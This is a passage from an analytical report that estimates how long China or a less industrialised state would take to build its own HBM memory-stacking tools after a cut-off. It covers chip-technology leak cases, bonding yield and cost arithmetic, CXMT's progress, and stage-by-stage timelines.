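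The larger estimate is weaker still. Prosecutors justified it partly by pointing out that chips make up 20.8 per cent of South Korea's exports, which measures the industry's size, not the harm. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China* reports an official estimate that put the combined damage from leaks abroad since 2017 at about 26 trillion won, based on expected sales and research spending. Adding those two together can count the same loss twice, because companies do research to earn those sales. Samsung also still has the process it spent 1.6 trillion won on.

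Prosecutors have a reason to choose high figures, since South Korea has decided to make the scale of damage a major factor in sentencing. None of these sums can be converted into years of development saved, because CXMT sells so much memory that a leak could cost Samsung trillions of won even if it brought CXMT's production forward by only a few months.

### Whether prison sentences deter leaks

| Defendant | Material | Latest reported stage | Outcome |
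|---|---|---|---|
| Former SEMES employees | Technology for 14 cleaning machines | Verdict, 2022 | 18 months |
| Vice president of an SK hynix partner | Cleaning recipes, transistor process, SEMES drawings | Supreme Court, June 2025 | 18 months |
| Chinese former SK hynix employee | 4,000 pages on manufacturing problems | Appeal, May 2025 | 5 years |
| Former SK hynix subcontractor employee | HBM packaging | Arrest, May 2025 | Allegation |
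| Former employee of SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary | Image sensors, hybrid bonding | Appeal, August 2026 | 18 months for image sensors; acquitted on bonding |
| Ten people linked to CXMT | DRAM process | Indictment, December 2025 | Allegations, apart from Jeon's conviction |
| Jeon, former Samsung researcher | DRAM process | First verdict, April 2026 | 7 years |
| Former Samsung department head | DRAM process, deposition machine drawings | Retrial, 2026 | 6 years 4 months |

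These sentences are harsher than most. The average sentence under the industrial technology law was 10.7 months between 2018 and 2022, according to TrendForce's *Semiconductor Tech Leaks Heat Up* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Penalties for Industrial Technology Leakage as Espionage* reports that courts gave probation to 292 of the 365 people sentenced over technology leaks in the eight years from January 2015.

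The rewards are large by comparison. According to TrendForce, CXMT pays some former Samsung staff 1.5 to 3 billion won a year for four to six years, three to five times what they earned before. Someone who earned 2 billion won a year instead of 500 million for five years would gain 7.5 billion won, or about $5 million.

South Korea has since tightened the law. An amendment that took effect on 13 September 2026 extends the crime of espionage, previously limited to helping an enemy state, to helping other foreign countries. The minimum penalty is three years in prison, according to Yoon & Yang's *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026). The Supreme Court has also ruled that passing secrets to an accomplice is a separate crime from using them. In May 2026 it overturned the acquittal of a former Samsung engineering employee after deciding that the ultrapure water technology deserved state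 protection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Leaked Industrial Technology Subject to State Protection*.

The new law may not protect bonder technology. It covers "state secrets" but does not define them, and Yoon & Yang expect courts to include only information roughly as important as national core technologies. The court that acquitted the former SK hynix employee had already decided that some hybrid bonding material did not qualify for a category with a lower threshold. A Hanmi engineer who took calibration procedures to China might therefore be prosecuted only under the older trade secret laws, and could avoid that by not returning.

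## From a working tool to working production

Even an exact copy of Hanmi's bonder could produce mostly scrap. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. Chinese companies can buy foreign bonders more easily than most other advanced chipmaking tools, so a lack of good bonders probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

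### Recipes, fillings and warping

A bonder needs a recipe, which lists the temperatures, forces and timings for each bond. The toolmaker can suggest starting values, but the right ones depend on the die's thickness, its bump layout and the material between the layers. Testing every combination of three values for each of six settings would take 729 trials. Engineers avoid most of them by changing several settings at once and separating the effects statistically, but they must repeat some of the work whenever the die, the film or the heater changes.

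The material between the dies is a separate chemistry problem. A non-conductive film has only a few seconds to flow and harden. Hardening too early holds the bumps apart, while hardening too late can let the die move when the bonding head releases it. Moulding compound is mostly fine silica particles in resin. The silica makes the compound expand less and conduct heat better, but it also thickens the liquid, and particles close to 5 micrometres across would jam in the gaps of a sixteen-high stack. Japanese companies such as Namics and Resonac supply HBM makers with these materials, so a cut-off that included materials could idle a factory even if all its bonders were made domestically.

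The filling also bends the stack, because it shrinks more than silicon as it cools. A typical moulding compound expands by about 10 parts per million per degree, nearly four times as much as silicon. Over 150 degrees of cooling, an unattached strip of compound as long as an HBM4 base would shrink 14 micrometres more than silicon of the same length. In the stack the two are stuck together, so the stack warps instead, which can pull joints apart at the corners. Much of this warping happens after the die has left the bonder, so engineers have to correct it by changing the compound, the cooling rate or the layers of wiring on the die.

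Even the leading memory makers still crack dies and lose yield when they stack twelve-high HBM4, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

### Testing dies before stacking

A manufacturer can't replace a bad die once it is inside a stack, so it has to find bad dies before stacking them. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM3 dies work when tested on the wafer. If CXMT stacked eight dies without testing them, all eight would work in about one stack in 4,400. Testing lets it discard the roughly 65 per cent that fail and stack only the rest.

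Tests on the wafer miss some faults, including cracks that form later, during thinning and dicing. Testing again after thinning would catch some of these faults, but the probes can damage the bumps.

A cut-off state would also have to build testers. TrendForce relays a claim from a Zhihu column that Hangzhou Changchuan is the only Chinese company able to mass-produce testers for memory devices above 256 gigabits. The evidence is weak, but if the claim is right, China has fewer suppliers of testers than of bonders.

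### What a bad bond costs

A stack of n bonds, each with yield y, has a yield of yⁿ. With twelve bonds, raising the bond yield from 97 to 99.9 per cent raises the stack yield from about 69 to about 99 per cent.

Even a bond yield of 99 per cent is demanding, because one bond contains thousands of joints. SK hynix reports 16,148 microbumps for HBM4. If each bond had that many joints and a single failed joint ruined the die, only one joint in 1.6 million could fail. Real stacks have some spare connections, which makes the target easier to meet. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If a failing heater concentrates the bad bonds in a few stacks, more stacks survive than the formula predicts.

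The cost of a working stack depends on the dies as well as the bonds:

cost per good stack = (n × c ÷ d + a) ÷ yⁿ

Here c is the cost of making one die, d is the share of dies that pass the test, and a is the cost of the base die, materials and assembly. The table uses invented figures for a twelve-high stack, with c at $10, d at 85 per cent and a at $60.

| Bond yield | Stacks that work | Stacks started per good one | Cost per good stack |
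|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 | $204 |
| 99% | 89% | 1.13 | $227 |
| 97% | 69% | 1.44 | $290 |
| 95% | 54% | 1.85 | $372 |
| 90% | 28% | 3.5 | $712 |
| 80% | 7% | 14.6 | $2,928 |

A commercial memory maker with a 90 per cent bond yield would lose its customers to rivals that could sell at a third of the price. At that yield, a government that wanted a million stacks a year would pay $485 million a year more than it would at 99 per cent. At 80 per cent, it would pay $2.7 billion more. Either would be a large waste, but CXMT alone raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in July 2026, according to The Investor.

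### How poor a yield a state could accept

The state could run short of wafers before it ran short of money. At 450 dies per wafer, making a million good twelve-high stacks a year would take about 3,000 wafers a month with a 99 per cent bond yield, 9,000 with 90 per cent and 38,000 with 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the worst of these cases would use only 11 per cent of it. But if only 35 per cent of the dies passed the test, the worst case would use more than a quarter of that capacity.

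The state would also need more bonders, but not an impossible number. If each bonded 1,000 dies an hour for 6,000 hours a year, three could make a million stacks a year with a 99 per cent bond yield. At 80 per cent, the state would need about thirty. Both numbers are probably too low, because real machines would stop often and might run more slowly, but the state could make up for a low yield by building more bonders.

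Reliability could set a stricter limit than cost. A process that ruins many stacks usually also makes some that barely pass their tests and fail later. If each stack had a 2 per cent chance of failing within a year, an accelerator with eight stacks would have a 15 per cent chance of losing at least one. A data centre could work around some broken accelerators, but it would have to keep replacing them.

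Chinese buyers already tolerate very poor yields. Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and that CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough HBM. If CXMT spends as much as SK hynix on each stack it attempts, a yield of 25 per cent instead of 70 makes each good stack 2.8 times as expensive, which could still be cheaper than HBM from unofficial channels.

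CXMT's larger loss may be the ordinary memory it gives up to make HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM delivers more than three times as many bits as one CXMT uses for HBM, at a higher profit margin. A government could order CXMT to make HBM anyway, but Chinese phone and computer makers would then have less memory to buy.

### How yield improves

Yield learning means finding out why products fail and removing the causes one by one. Its speed depends partly on how many failures engineers see. Suppose a fault ruins one bond in a thousand. Ten twelve-high stacks contain 120 bonds, so the fault has an 11 per cent chance of appearing. A thousand stacks would contain about twelve examples, which might be enough to trace them all to the same bond head or part of the wafer.

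Higher production volume speeds up learning, and it matters more as yield rises because the remaining faults are rarer. A small secret production line could fix its most common faults and then stay at a mediocre yield for years.

The other limit is feedback time, the delay between changing something and learning whether it helped. TrendForce reported in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from the start of a wafer to the finished product. An engineer who changes how the vias are etched can therefore complete fewer than two full rounds of trial and correction a year.

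Bonding experiments can go much faster. Engineers can keep a stock of finished dies, so they can change a setting and inspect the new stacks within days. They can also practise on dies that failed the electrical test, since most of these are physically sound. If each round halved the failure rate, cutting it from 4 per cent of bonds to 0.5 per cent would take three rounds. Those rounds could take a month or two if the fault was in a bonder setting, but more than a year and a half if it was in the vias.

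Learning also depends on cooperation between the toolmaker and the memory maker. For example, the memory maker can find out that the seventh layer failed, and the toolmaker may see in the bonder's records that one head ran a few degrees cold. Finding the cause takes both facts. Memory makers often hesitate to share what they know because a toolmaker can take it to their rivals. A government could order the companies to cooperate, which might give a state program an advantage over a commercial one.

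Wang and colleagues describe two of CXMT's packaging and testing partners next to its factory in Hefei, one of which earns more than 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT. CXMT also works with Tongfu Microelectronics, a large packaging company. If a bonder maker placed engineers at these sites, they could examine a bad stack on the day it failed.

Established companies can reach high yields quickly. TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that Samsung raised its HBM4 yield from below 60 per cent in February 2026 to 80 per cent by August, ahead of its year-end target. SK hynix was approaching 80 per cent on HBM3E by May 2024, two months after starting mass production, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets*. Companies count yield in different ways, which may be why Reuters' sources gave a lower figure for SK hynix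 two years later.

CXMT has also improved its yields before, though on a simpler product. *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*, by AleksandarK, cites a Citigroup analysis that put CXMT's yield on DDR5, a type of ordinary memory, at about 80 per cent, up from 50 per cent when production began. DDR5 needs no stacking, so this is better evidence that CXMT can improve its HBM dies than that it can improve its bonding.

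Experience with ordinary memory does not always transfer to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron had made DRAM for decades, but in 2024 its expected HBM capacity was about half what the industry had forecast. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributes the shortfall mainly to inexperience with through-silicon vias.

### Samsung's nineteen months

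Samsung's experience is the best test of whether good tools are enough. It could buy bonders from any supplier, owned the toolmaker SEMES and had made DRAM for decades, yet it needed nineteen months to get Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, to accept its twelve-high HBM3E memory.

Samsung sent Nvidia HBM3 and HBM3E samples in 2023. In February 2024 it became the first company to develop a twelve-high HBM3E stack, and sent samples of that too. Nvidia was not satisfied. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Secures Major Client, Restores Prestige in Both Memory and Non-Memory Sectors* attributes this to excess heat and poor yield. Samsung put Jun Young-hyun in charge of its chip division in May 2024. Jun set up a dedicated HBM team in July and had engineers rebuild the DRAM design process from scratch.

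SK hynix started mass production of its own twelve-high version in September 2024. Early in 2025, after meeting Nvidia's leadership, Jun told the team to rework the DRAM die used in HBM3E, according to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce. The report credits this redesign with solving the heat problem.

A working die did not guarantee that the finished stack would pass. Samsung's new die reportedly passed Nvidia's test on its own in May 2025, but the complete package still had to pass further tests. Samsung failed its third attempt in June, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025), and passed in September, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification* (2025). By then Nvidia already had two other suppliers, and RCR Wireless expected Samsung's first shipments to be small (*Samsung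 secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips*).

None of these accounts cites the bonder as a cause. Packaging may have contributed to the heat, because Samsung fills its stacks with film, which conducts heat less well than moulding compound. But the reported fix was a new DRAM die, so a state that copied every packaging tool perfectly could still have this problem.

Nineteen months is a poor estimate of how long a cut-off state would need, because much of the delay came from Nvidia's standards. Samsung was already selling HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom while it failed Nvidia's tests. Nvidia had accepted Samsung's eight-high HBM3E, but only for the H20, a less powerful accelerator for the Chinese market, according to SamMobile (2025). A state making its own accelerators could also settle for less powerful ones, running them more slowly to keep them cool. But it would have much less experience than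 Samsung in diagnosing faults.

### CXMT's progress

CXMT has repeatedly missed its HBM targets, but it has started on a newer generation sooner than expected. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. It also mentioned claims that CXMT's yield was only slightly below Samsung's, but those claims now look far too optimistic.

CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026. According to a Korean report cited in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba), by the spring it had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies for samples. In August, *CXMT Puts the Spotlight on 'Low-Power DRAM,' an HBM Alternative* (Kim, 2026) attributed the delay to low yield and an unstable process for making vias, which a better bonder would not have stabilized.

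CXMT may have decided to skip HBM3. In June, Wang and colleagues thought this was increasingly likely because Chinese customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027. On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. The next day, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, with mass production possible in 2027. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors.

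CXMT's product is labeled HBM3E, but one of Reuters' sources said that in testing it performed more like SK hynix's HBM3. CXMT had begun developing the product as early as 2024 and had sent customers two versions, one with changes meant to improve the yield. People familiar with the company told The Information that it was still three to five years behind the leaders.

Reports differ on how far production has come since then. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. 장 (2026) reported in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* on 7 December that, according to one analysis, CXMT had begun mass production with a yield of 40 per cent. Both could be right if production has only just started. A rise in yield from 20–30 per cent in October to 40 per cent in December would be fast, though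 the figures may cover different versions or count different losses.

CXMT's share offering does not clearly show that the company was putting ordinary memory ahead of HBM. Its prospectus does not mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and assigns 20.5 billion yuan to production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion to research. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, took the omission as a sign that ordinary memory came first, and the high profits on ordinary memory at the time support that reading. But better DRAM lines would also help CXMT make HBM dies, and a company facing export controls has good reason not to advertise work on AI memory. CXMT also raised nearly twice as much as the prospectus had assigned.

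### What CXMT's yields imply about its tools

Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield on eight-high HBM3 as 35 per cent for the dies and 70 per cent for stacking and packaging, or about 25 per cent overall. If all the packaging losses came from bonding, each bond would succeed 95.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, the stacking and packaging yield for a twelve-high stack would be 59 per cent.

Better bonding would help CXMT less than better dies. Raising the bond yield to 99 per cent would increase the overall yield from 25 to only 32 per cent. Raising the die yield to 85 per cent, which Wang and colleagues treat as normal for mature DRAM of this type, would increase the overall yield to 60 per cent. They still call stacking "the major obstacle", which is hard to reconcile with their figures unless they mean the taller stacks that CXMT wants to make next.

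CXMT's lack of EUV scanners probably does not explain the poor die yield. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that CXMT can keep using older lithography, as Micron did, up to the DRAM generation Micron calls 1β, two generations beyond the one CXMT now uses for most of its memory. CXMT can therefore improve its dies considerably before it needs EUV.

No public source confirms which bonders CXMT uses for HBM, or whether any of them are Chinese. In January, Tom's Hardware could not establish whether CXMT had qualified Naura's HBM tools. CXMT may be the memory maker that uses Hwatsing's polishers on its HBM line. TrendForce relays a report that Chinese suppliers may have provided more than half the equipment in one new memory factory, including tools for "vertical chip-layer stacking". That phrase seems to refer to the layers in flash memory, which manufacturers build by deposition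 and etching, without a bonder.

Even CXMT's stacking method is uncertain. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that CXMT would use mass reflow with moulded underfill, but Wang and colleagues consider the question open. Hefei's state investors have taken control of Wenyi Technology, which makes chip-moulding equipment. That would fit that method, although chip packagers also need such equipment for ordinary products.

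CXMT's yields therefore don't measure how well Chinese bonders work. If CXMT uses imported bonders, as seems likely, switching to domestic ones after a cut-off would probably lower its packaging yield at first. But it would keep its experience with dies, vias, materials and testing, so it would have less to learn than a company starting from nothing.

CXMT could make a great deal of memory even with poor yields. Wang and colleagues expect it to have nearly 30,000 wafers a month of HBM capacity by the end of 2026. At 450 dies per wafer and an overall yield of 25 per cent, that capacity would produce about 420,000 eight-high stacks a month, enough for some 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Downing's report suggests that actual output is still far lower.

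### XMC's hybrid bonding line

XMC has the opposite problem from CXMT. It can draw on YMTC's experience with hybrid bonding, but it has no HBM dies of its own to stack. XMC would have to get them from a DRAM maker, probably CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware discussed a possible partnership in which YMTC would contribute its bonding expertise.

CXMT's low die yield would make that partnership difficult, because YMTC joins whole wafers and so cannot leave out the bad dies. With 35 per cent of dies working, stacking CXMT's wafers eight high would give only about one good stack from every 80 wafers. Even a state that did not care about cost could hardly accept that. XMC would need wafers with far more working dies, or would have to learn to bond single tested dies, which YMTC's flash memory does not require.

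XMC's planned line is also small. If its 3,000 wafers a month were all memory wafers with 450 dies each, the line would make about 170,000 eight-high stacks a month at perfect yield. At CXMT's overall yield, it would make about 42,000, a tenth of what CXMT could make with its expected capacity.

Huawei may have another source. Downing reports that the company is shipping accelerator memory under its own name without identifying the maker. Huawei could be using a Chinese packaging line that nobody has described publicly, or stacking dies it bought abroad before the controls. Until the supplier is known, the records of CXMT and XMC may understate how much HBM China can already assemble.

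## Estimating how long replication takes

If China lost all foreign packaging tools, parts and servicing at the end of 2026, it would probably need three to four years to reach volume production of HBM with its own tools, though anywhere from two to six years is plausible. A state with good general industry but hardly any chip-tool makers would probably need more than ten years. No state has gone through such a cut-off, so these figures are the sum of separate estimates for each stage, based on the few comparable cases.

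### Adding up the stages

replication time = longest development path + integration + qualification + fleet build-up

A state can develop its bonder, grinder, parts and materials at the same time, so development takes as long as the slowest of them. The state must then integrate everything on one memory line, complete qualification, and build up its fleet of tools to reach volume production.

The slowest path tends to take longer than the estimates for individual paths suggest. If four independent paths each have a 50 per cent chance of finishing within a year, the chance that all four do is about 6 per cent. To raise that to 50 per cent, each path would need an 84 per cent chance.

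The formula also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. A state could build its fleet during qualification, which would save at most the length of the shorter stage. But if the trials exposed a design fault, the state would have to rework every machine it had built.

### Hanwha's five years

Hanwha Semitech is the best-documented new maker of thermocompression bonders. It began developing one in 2020 and won its first SK hynix order on 14 March 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines*. The order was for new lines making twelve-high HBM3E and was worth 21 billion won (about $15 million), enough for seven machines at Hanmi's usual price.

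Hanwha launched the bonder in 2024, and its SK hynix contracts for 2025 had reached about 80.5 billion won by September, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek to Launch 'Hybrid Bonder' Early Next Year* (2025). Development therefore took about four years, and the first order came three to fifteen months after the launch. Within another six months, Hanwha had orders for roughly 27 machines. SK hynix could have started testing before the launch, so qualification may have taken longer than the gap between launch and first order.

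Hanwha already had long experience with related equipment. Its entry in the SEMI directory dates its first machine for mounting chips on circuit boards to 1989 and its research on packaging equipment to 1993. It introduced a wire bonder in 1996, a flip-chip bonder in 2009 and an ordinary die bonder in 2020. It could also buy parts from anywhere, and SK hynix wanted a second supplier.

On the other hand, a government could spend more than Hanwha, which spent about 30 billion won ($21 million) on chip-equipment research in the first half of 2025. It could easily pay several teams that much to try different designs at once, which would reduce the risk of choosing a bad one, but it would still need to run long endurance tests.

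### How Chinese etchers and deposition tools caught on

Chinese toolmakers had small market shares for many years before their sales grew quickly. Naura was founded in 2001, but in 2019 Chinese companies still had under 3 per cent of the world market for etching and cleaning tools and 2 per cent for deposition tools, according to CSET. By 2025 their shares were 10.2 and 9.8 per cent respectively, according to CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that Naura rose from eighth to fifth among the world's chip toolmakers between 2022 and 2025.

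Chinese polishers gained market share even more abruptly. The polisher maker Hwatsing started in 2013, building on research that Tsinghua University had begun in 2000. The Chinese share of the world market was still 1.5 per cent in 2022, but almost 11 per cent a year later. No company could have done the engineering for that in a year, so customers must have started buying machines that had been in development for much longer. A cut-off could produce a similar jump for any tool that already works but sells poorly. It would do less for thermocompression bonders, because no Chinese one is known to be ready for HBM.

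The flash memory maker YMTC, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2022, is the closest thing to a real test of a cut-off. Two years later, AMEC, Naura and Piotech were taking over major production steps, but YMTC still relied on key tools from ASML and Lam, according to TechNode (2024). Tom's Hardware reported that by 2026 Chinese tools made up about 45 per cent of YMTC's equipment, the highest share of any Chinese chipmaker, and just over half in its third factory.

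YMTC wants at least 60 per cent of the equipment in its fourth factory to be Chinese, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Wang's *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (2026) gives the upper end of the plan as 70 per cent. Construction is due to start in 2027, and YMTC has not yet placed formal orders. So even with experienced domestic suppliers, YMTC expects to need some foreign tools more than four years after the listing.

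Packaging tools should be easier to replace in one respect, because stacking memory does not require fine lithography. Lithography is YMTC's most obvious gap, and the company still imports its lithography machines. The Chinese company AMIES, which makes simpler lithography machines for packaging and other uses, delivered its 500th in August 2025, according to American Affairs.

### What the 35 per cent figure measures

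The China Semiconductor Industry Association put the domestic share of chip equipment used in China at 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, against a 2025 target of 30 per cent, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The figure can't support a forecast of when China will replace its remaining foreign equipment, though continued growth of ten points a year would put that in the middle of 2032.

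For one thing, it counts machines, and Chinese machines tend to be cheaper. The Chinese research firm Jiwei, cited in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, also gives 35 per cent by that measure, but only about 23 per cent of the money spent on new equipment in 2025. The research firm MIR puts the share at 21 per cent by value for front-end equipment, the machines that make the circuits on a wafer.

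It is also unclear which machines the 35 per cent covers. The source describes it as the share of all machines installed in Chinese factories. If a year's purchases make up 15 per cent of that total (an invented figure), about 92 per cent of the new machines would have to be Chinese to raise the share from 25 to 35 per cent. That is implausible, so the figure probably covers only machines installed in 2025.

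The breakdown by type of tool raises further doubts. TrendForce puts the domestic share for lithography at 18 per cent, while CSET puts Chinese companies' share of the world lithography market at 0.2 per cent. China buys about 37 per cent of the world's chip equipment. If it buys a similar share of lithography machines, 0.2 per cent of the world market equals about half a per cent of China's lithography purchases.

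Even a perfect average would be little help in estimating replication time, because one missing tool can stop a production line. If a line needed ten types of tool and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of having a usable Chinese version (invented figures), the chance of having all ten would be 35 per cent.

MIR finds that Chinese suppliers' share of China's spending on packaging and testing equipment rose from 19 to 36 per cent between 2021 and 2025. CSET, however, finds that Chinese companies lost world market share in every major category of this equipment in 2025. Both findings can be right if demand grew faster abroad than in China. According to SEMI, spending on all chip equipment rose 90 per cent in Taiwan that year and fell slightly in China. Neither MIR nor CSET separates HBM bonders from much simpler machines.

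### Whether a cut-off speeds up substitution

A former Naura employee's account supports American Affairs' argument that US controls pushed Chinese factories towards domestic tools. The employee told Reuters that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had preferred American equipment and hardly gave local firms a chance until the 2023 restrictions left Chinese factories with no choice (Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025).

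Sales figures fit this argument. The controls hit etchers hard, and MIR reports that the domestic share of China's spending on them rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 37 per cent in 2025. Japan's controls mostly cover front-end tools, and the combined sales to China of three Japanese makers of such tools fell by nearly 20 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Disco, which makes grinders and dicing saws, increased its sales there by nearly 10 per cent.

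McGuire disagrees, arguing that the controls have slowed China's progress in advanced chipmaking and would have slowed it more if allies had matched them. Chinese toolmakers have also grown for reasons other than the controls. China began its big push for domestic chips in 2014 and 2015 and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

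Beijing can also guarantee customers for its toolmakers without any US action. By late 2025 it was telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment for new capacity had to be Chinese, though it relaxed the rule for advanced lines. One Reuters source said the rule had sped up Naura's work on etchers.

Two comparisons weaken the case that export controls sped up China's development of its own tools. The domestic share of spending on packaging and testing equipment, most of which China could still import, nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. The share for front-end equipment, the main target of the controls, also roughly doubled. In lithography, where the controls are strictest, Chinese companies have not produced a competitive machine despite guaranteed demand. SMEE, a Chinese toolmaker, delivered its first 28-nanometre scanner about three years late.

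The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a cut-off can reduce a country's chip output for years and still leave its toolmakers stronger. For thermocompression bonders, the argument about customers is fairly convincing, because Chinese companies already have prototypes and mainly lack trials on memory lines. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* calls the lack of close feedback from factories the critical barrier for Chinese tools in advanced chipmaking generally.

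But all this evidence comes from a partial cut-off. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA each still earned more than 30 per cent of their sales from China in fiscal 2025, KrASIA reported. Chinese toolmakers could also still buy many foreign parts. A complete cut-off would probably shorten qualification, because bonder makers would have eager customers, but it could lengthen development, because they would lose their imported parts.

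### The estimate for China

The estimate is for HBM stacks of eight or twelve memory dies, at a yield that a government would accept but a commercial buyer might not. It assumes that CXMT can supply enough working dies. Four development paths matter most.

| Development path in China | Low (years) | Middle | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonder suited to thin memory dies | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | Prototypes exist, but none is known to have stacked HBM |
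| Heaters and other parts | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 | One endurance test takes about eight months, and a failure means another |
| Thinning and dicing tools | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Hwatsing already sells grinders in batches but may need foreign spindles |
| Filling materials and testers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | Little public evidence |

All four have to succeed, so the longest path should take more than 0.75 years, the highest middle value in the table. A reasonable middle estimate is 1.25 years, with a range from six months to three years. The public record does not support a much lower figure. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) describes much of the new packaging equipment from Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing as still in early validation.

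| Stage (years) | China: low | China: middle | China: high | Little tool industry: low | Little tool industry: middle | Little tool industry: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest development path | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Integration | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Qualification | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fleet build-up | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.25 | 7 | 6.5 | 11 | 20 |

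Integrating the new tools should be fairly quick in China, because CXMT already runs an HBM process and can test a new bonder setting within days. It would take longer if the tools required changes to the vias, since each round of trial and correction would then take more than six months.

The qualification figures are based on Hanwha's wait of up to fifteen months for its first order and the roughly one year between ASMPT's failure at SK hynix and its next order there. A Chinese memory maker with no alternative would have good reason to finish qualification sooner. The high figure allows for one serious failure and a redesign.

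For the fleet, orders for about 27 Hanwha machines in about six months suggest that a new bonder maker can grow quickly. Installing the machines also takes time. According to DIGITIMES, YMTC was fitting out its third factory in 2026, planned to start production late that year and expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. Parts shortages could slow this down even without a cut-off. Chinese toolmakers have record orders stretching into 2027, but Li (2026) warns in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that component deliveries could hold them up.

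### A state with little tool industry

The second estimate is for a state that makes cars, electronics or machine tools but almost no chip equipment. It would have to develop polishers, plating machines and via etchers as well as bonders and grinders, and it would start without an experienced toolmaker to lead the work.

Hanwha needed four years to develop a thermocompression bonder after decades of making related machines, so four years is an optimistic estimate for the slowest part of a beginner's work. To match it, a beginner would probably need foreign engineers and a few imported machines to study. Starting from its work on chip mounters, Hanwha took three years to produce its first packaging machine and sixteen to produce a flip-chip bonder. Hwatsing took about ten years from its founding to win a noticeable share of the polisher market. Neither company was working under a national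 emergency, so the middle estimate is seven years rather than ten or more.

The table also assumes that this state can get memory dies. Few countries make DRAM, and a state that had to build that industry as well could take much longer.

### Tools imported before the cut-off

Even a small stockpile of foreign bonders could let a state keep making HBM while it developed its own, though it would not shorten replication time. The HBM capacity that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have by the end of 2026 would yield about 57 million good dies a year if 35 per cent passed their tests. A bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour for 6,000 hours a year places 6 million. Even if each bonder placed only a third as many, 28 would be enough. If CXMT's die yield rose to 85 per cent, it would need about 69.

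Some machines would break down for good without foreign parts:

machines still working = machines at the start × (1 − share lost each year)^years

If a state lost 20 per cent of its bonders a year (an invented figure) and needed 28 working after 3.25 years, it would have to start with about 58, which would cost about $120 million at Hanmi's prices. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Chinese memory makers were showing strong interest in Hanmi's machines, but it cited no sales to them.

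SK hynix's dependence on Hanmi's engineers suggests that losing service could hurt sooner than losing parts. Before a cut-off, Chinese operators could learn to do more of the maintenance themselves. According to Reuters' sources, Naura has already developed replacements for worn wafer holders in machines that Lam could no longer service. 3DTested reported that TechInsights, a research firm, found that YMTC's installed tools were showing signs of age and that Chinese replacements performed considerably worse. But YMTC's first two factories together still make 200,000 wafers a month.

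A large stockpile could also delay replication, because a memory maker with enough working Hanmi bonders might test Chinese ones only if the government forced it to.

### Slow tools, moving targets and AI

Accepting slow or wasteful bonders would save only months. It might take six months off development and three off qualification, but add three months to build the extra machines. The middle estimate for China would then fall from 3.25 to 2.75 years.

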